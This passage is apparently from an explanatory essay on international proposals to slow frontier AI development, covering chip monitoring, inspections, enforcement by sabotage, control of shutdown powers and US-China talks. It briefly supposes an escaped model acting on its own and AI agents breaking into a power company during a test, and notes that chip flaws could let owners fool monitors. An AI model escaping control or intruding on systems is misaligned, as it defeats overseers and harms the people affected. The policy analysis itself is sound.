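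Remote checks are not ready either. Today's chips have security flaws that an owner could use to fool a monitor, and Scher and colleagues estimate that good built-in controls are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or the chips would have to stay switched off.

Some of the groundwork exists. The American government's AI plan of July 2025 recommended checking where exported chips are, though TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches* (2025) found the details unclear. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and physical security under a policy on selling certain chips to China. These measures help officials track American exports, but they do not let China check American data centres.

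### When a country cheats or leaves

The draft agreement's rule for surprise inspections is weak. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously to send them. Since the United States and China would be the council's first members, either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this part of the draft is modelled, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

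Each country would also have its own spies, and the draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small, closely watched group. Watching this group would help inspectors, but governments would also be tracking scientists who had done nothing wrong.

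If sanctions failed, the draft would allow a member to sabotage or bomb a data centre, provided it explained itself publicly and stopped once the danger was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country with nuclear weapons seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory. The threat of attack might deter a small country, but between the United States and China it could start the war that an agreement is partly meant to prevent.

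Plan A's remote switches are less violent, but they leave a different danger. Companies would keep adding chips during the slowdown and publish methods that the members had judged too dangerous to use. Forethought calls this build-up "dry tinder". A country that left the agreement could apply all the banned methods at once, and might have superintelligence within a week. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, describes a collapse of the deal as a more serious risk than a secret project. The proposed remedy is to prepare for each side to destroy the other's computing power if the deal fails.

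### Who would hold the switch

An official who can turn off any large data centre has more power than one who can only block a new model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market, but the company kept selling its older ones. A government that could shut down the chips could stop everything the company sold. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each also shut down data centres in other countries, including those that ran a hospital's software or an opposition newspaper's website. A hacker who gained control of the shutdown system could do the same.

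The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that a danger might justify this kind of control, and much more, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing electricity through metal between sheets of glass, a possibility that physicists before the 1930s could not have ruled out.

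Bostrom argues that if a million people could destroy a city and one in a million wanted to, a police force that caught 99% of murderers afterwards would be useless, because the state would have to stop every attempt in advance. For the extreme case, he imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, monitored by computers for signs of forbidden work. He thinks that if we invented a technology this destructive, a society unable to watch people this closely, or to act together across borders, would probably not survive. He doesn't recommend building the system now, and he accepts that it could help a tyrant.

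Neither plan for chips goes nearly that far, because chips are much easier to watch than people. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. The paperwork is similar, but the medicine controls don't let a foreign government shut down a factory. It matters more whether the rules would stay limited to large data centres. If AI abilities that now need 10,000 chips one day needed only a laptop, governments would have to choose between giving up the limit and watching ordinary people. Scher and colleagues call watching ordinary people morally undesirable, which is one of their reasons for restricting research first.

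They also reply that doing nothing concentrates power too. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that power will stay dispersed if governments leave AI alone, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that one company will get so far ahead, or who thinks a government with a switch would be just as hard to remove.

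### Defence and resilience instead

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, and software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws. A good air filter protects people from both natural and engineered viruses without anyone having to know where the virus came from, and without giving officials power over anyone else.

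In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more directly to restriction. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They think keeping powerful AI in a few hands would require severe surveillance, reduce competition and make everyone depend on a few systems. If the restriction failed, society would have had little practice at coping. They would rather build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as incident reporting, better ordinary security and wide access to AI for defenders.

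Resilience works well against many of the harms in earlier cases. Companies can repair software after an attack, and banks can reverse fraudulent payments. It works less well where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Scher and colleagues point out that defending against an engineered disease may cost far more than making one, and that even when defence eventually wins, attackers may have a dangerous head start. For example, a virus could spread around the world long before most buildings had better air filters.

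The speed of recent progress also weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They distinguish between what AI can do and how fast people put it to use. AI can improve very quickly while hospitals and factories change slowly. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, and an escaped model can act without any customer adopting it. So their argument is strongest for ordinary businesses and weakest for AI laboratories.

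Governments can pursue more than one approach. Better filters and software would be useful even if an agreement succeeded, and more useful if it failed. Buterin himself has described a temporary limit on computing power as a possible last resort.

### Washington and Beijing respond

Neither the Chinese nor the US government welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. He had also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump dismissed a slowdown for nearly the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins."

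Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what co-operation could look like if America wanted China's help with safety while denying it chips. The draft agreement would address this by normally letting members buy AI chips from one another once they had accepted inspections. But America would then have to give up the chip restrictions that Amodei considers essential to its lead.

The two governments have agreed on smaller steps. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. Trump said afterwards that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before their next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to share good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China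 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Trump spoke against global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed.

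The incident channel could help even without a slowdown. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent a dangerous response. But *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes an investor who asks what counts as an "incident" and who will answer the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the same newspaper that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if such a plan goes ahead, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

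### Checks on the power to halt

The main protection in the draft agreement is joint control. The United States and China could each veto the technical agency's decisions, so neither could use the agency against the other. The vetoes do little to protect anyone else. If both governments wanted to stop a company in Brazil, for example, no other member could prevent it. Adding countries to the council would help, but if each new member also had a veto, the council might be unable to respond to a real danger.

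Buterin suggested a design in 2025 that would make selective punishment harder. Large AI chips would need a new digital permission every week, signed by three international bodies. The same permission would work for every chip, so the signatories could not slow one country or company without slowing all of them. This would make the system hard to abuse for political revenge, but also useless against a single cheat. The signatories might hesitate to withhold permission because they would be stopping their own countries' chips too.

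Monitoring can also be less intrusive than people fear. Slower cables limit training without anyone reading customers' messages, and power meters measure electricity use without recording what a chatbot writes. The draft would let inspectors examine code at the developer's site but not take copies away, and would allow lighter access at military sites. Some researchers doubt that this is enough. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, who had advised the American government on chip exports, describes spending months looking for a way to detect only the most dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy, and concluding that there was probably none. If that is right, the more an agreement tries to control how people use existing models, the more of their messages inspectors will have to read.

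Public computing power would help people who depend on the companies the rules favour. California's SB 53, for example, created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though building it depends on later funding. Universities and start-ups could use such a cluster to test models, or to train their own within the limits. Officials would decide who got time on it, so the cluster would need published criteria and an independent board to give critics of the government a fair chance.

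Expiry dates suit some of these powers better than others. Under the draft, the head of the technical agency could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The same rule would suit an order to halt a particular data centre, as the Atlantic Council has proposed for orders against models. A fixed end date for the whole agreement would be riskier, because every country could have its chips ready for that day. The draft would let the council cap the number of new AI chips made each year. A cap would leave less computing power available if the agreement ended, but it would also make existing chips more valuable to the companies that owned them.
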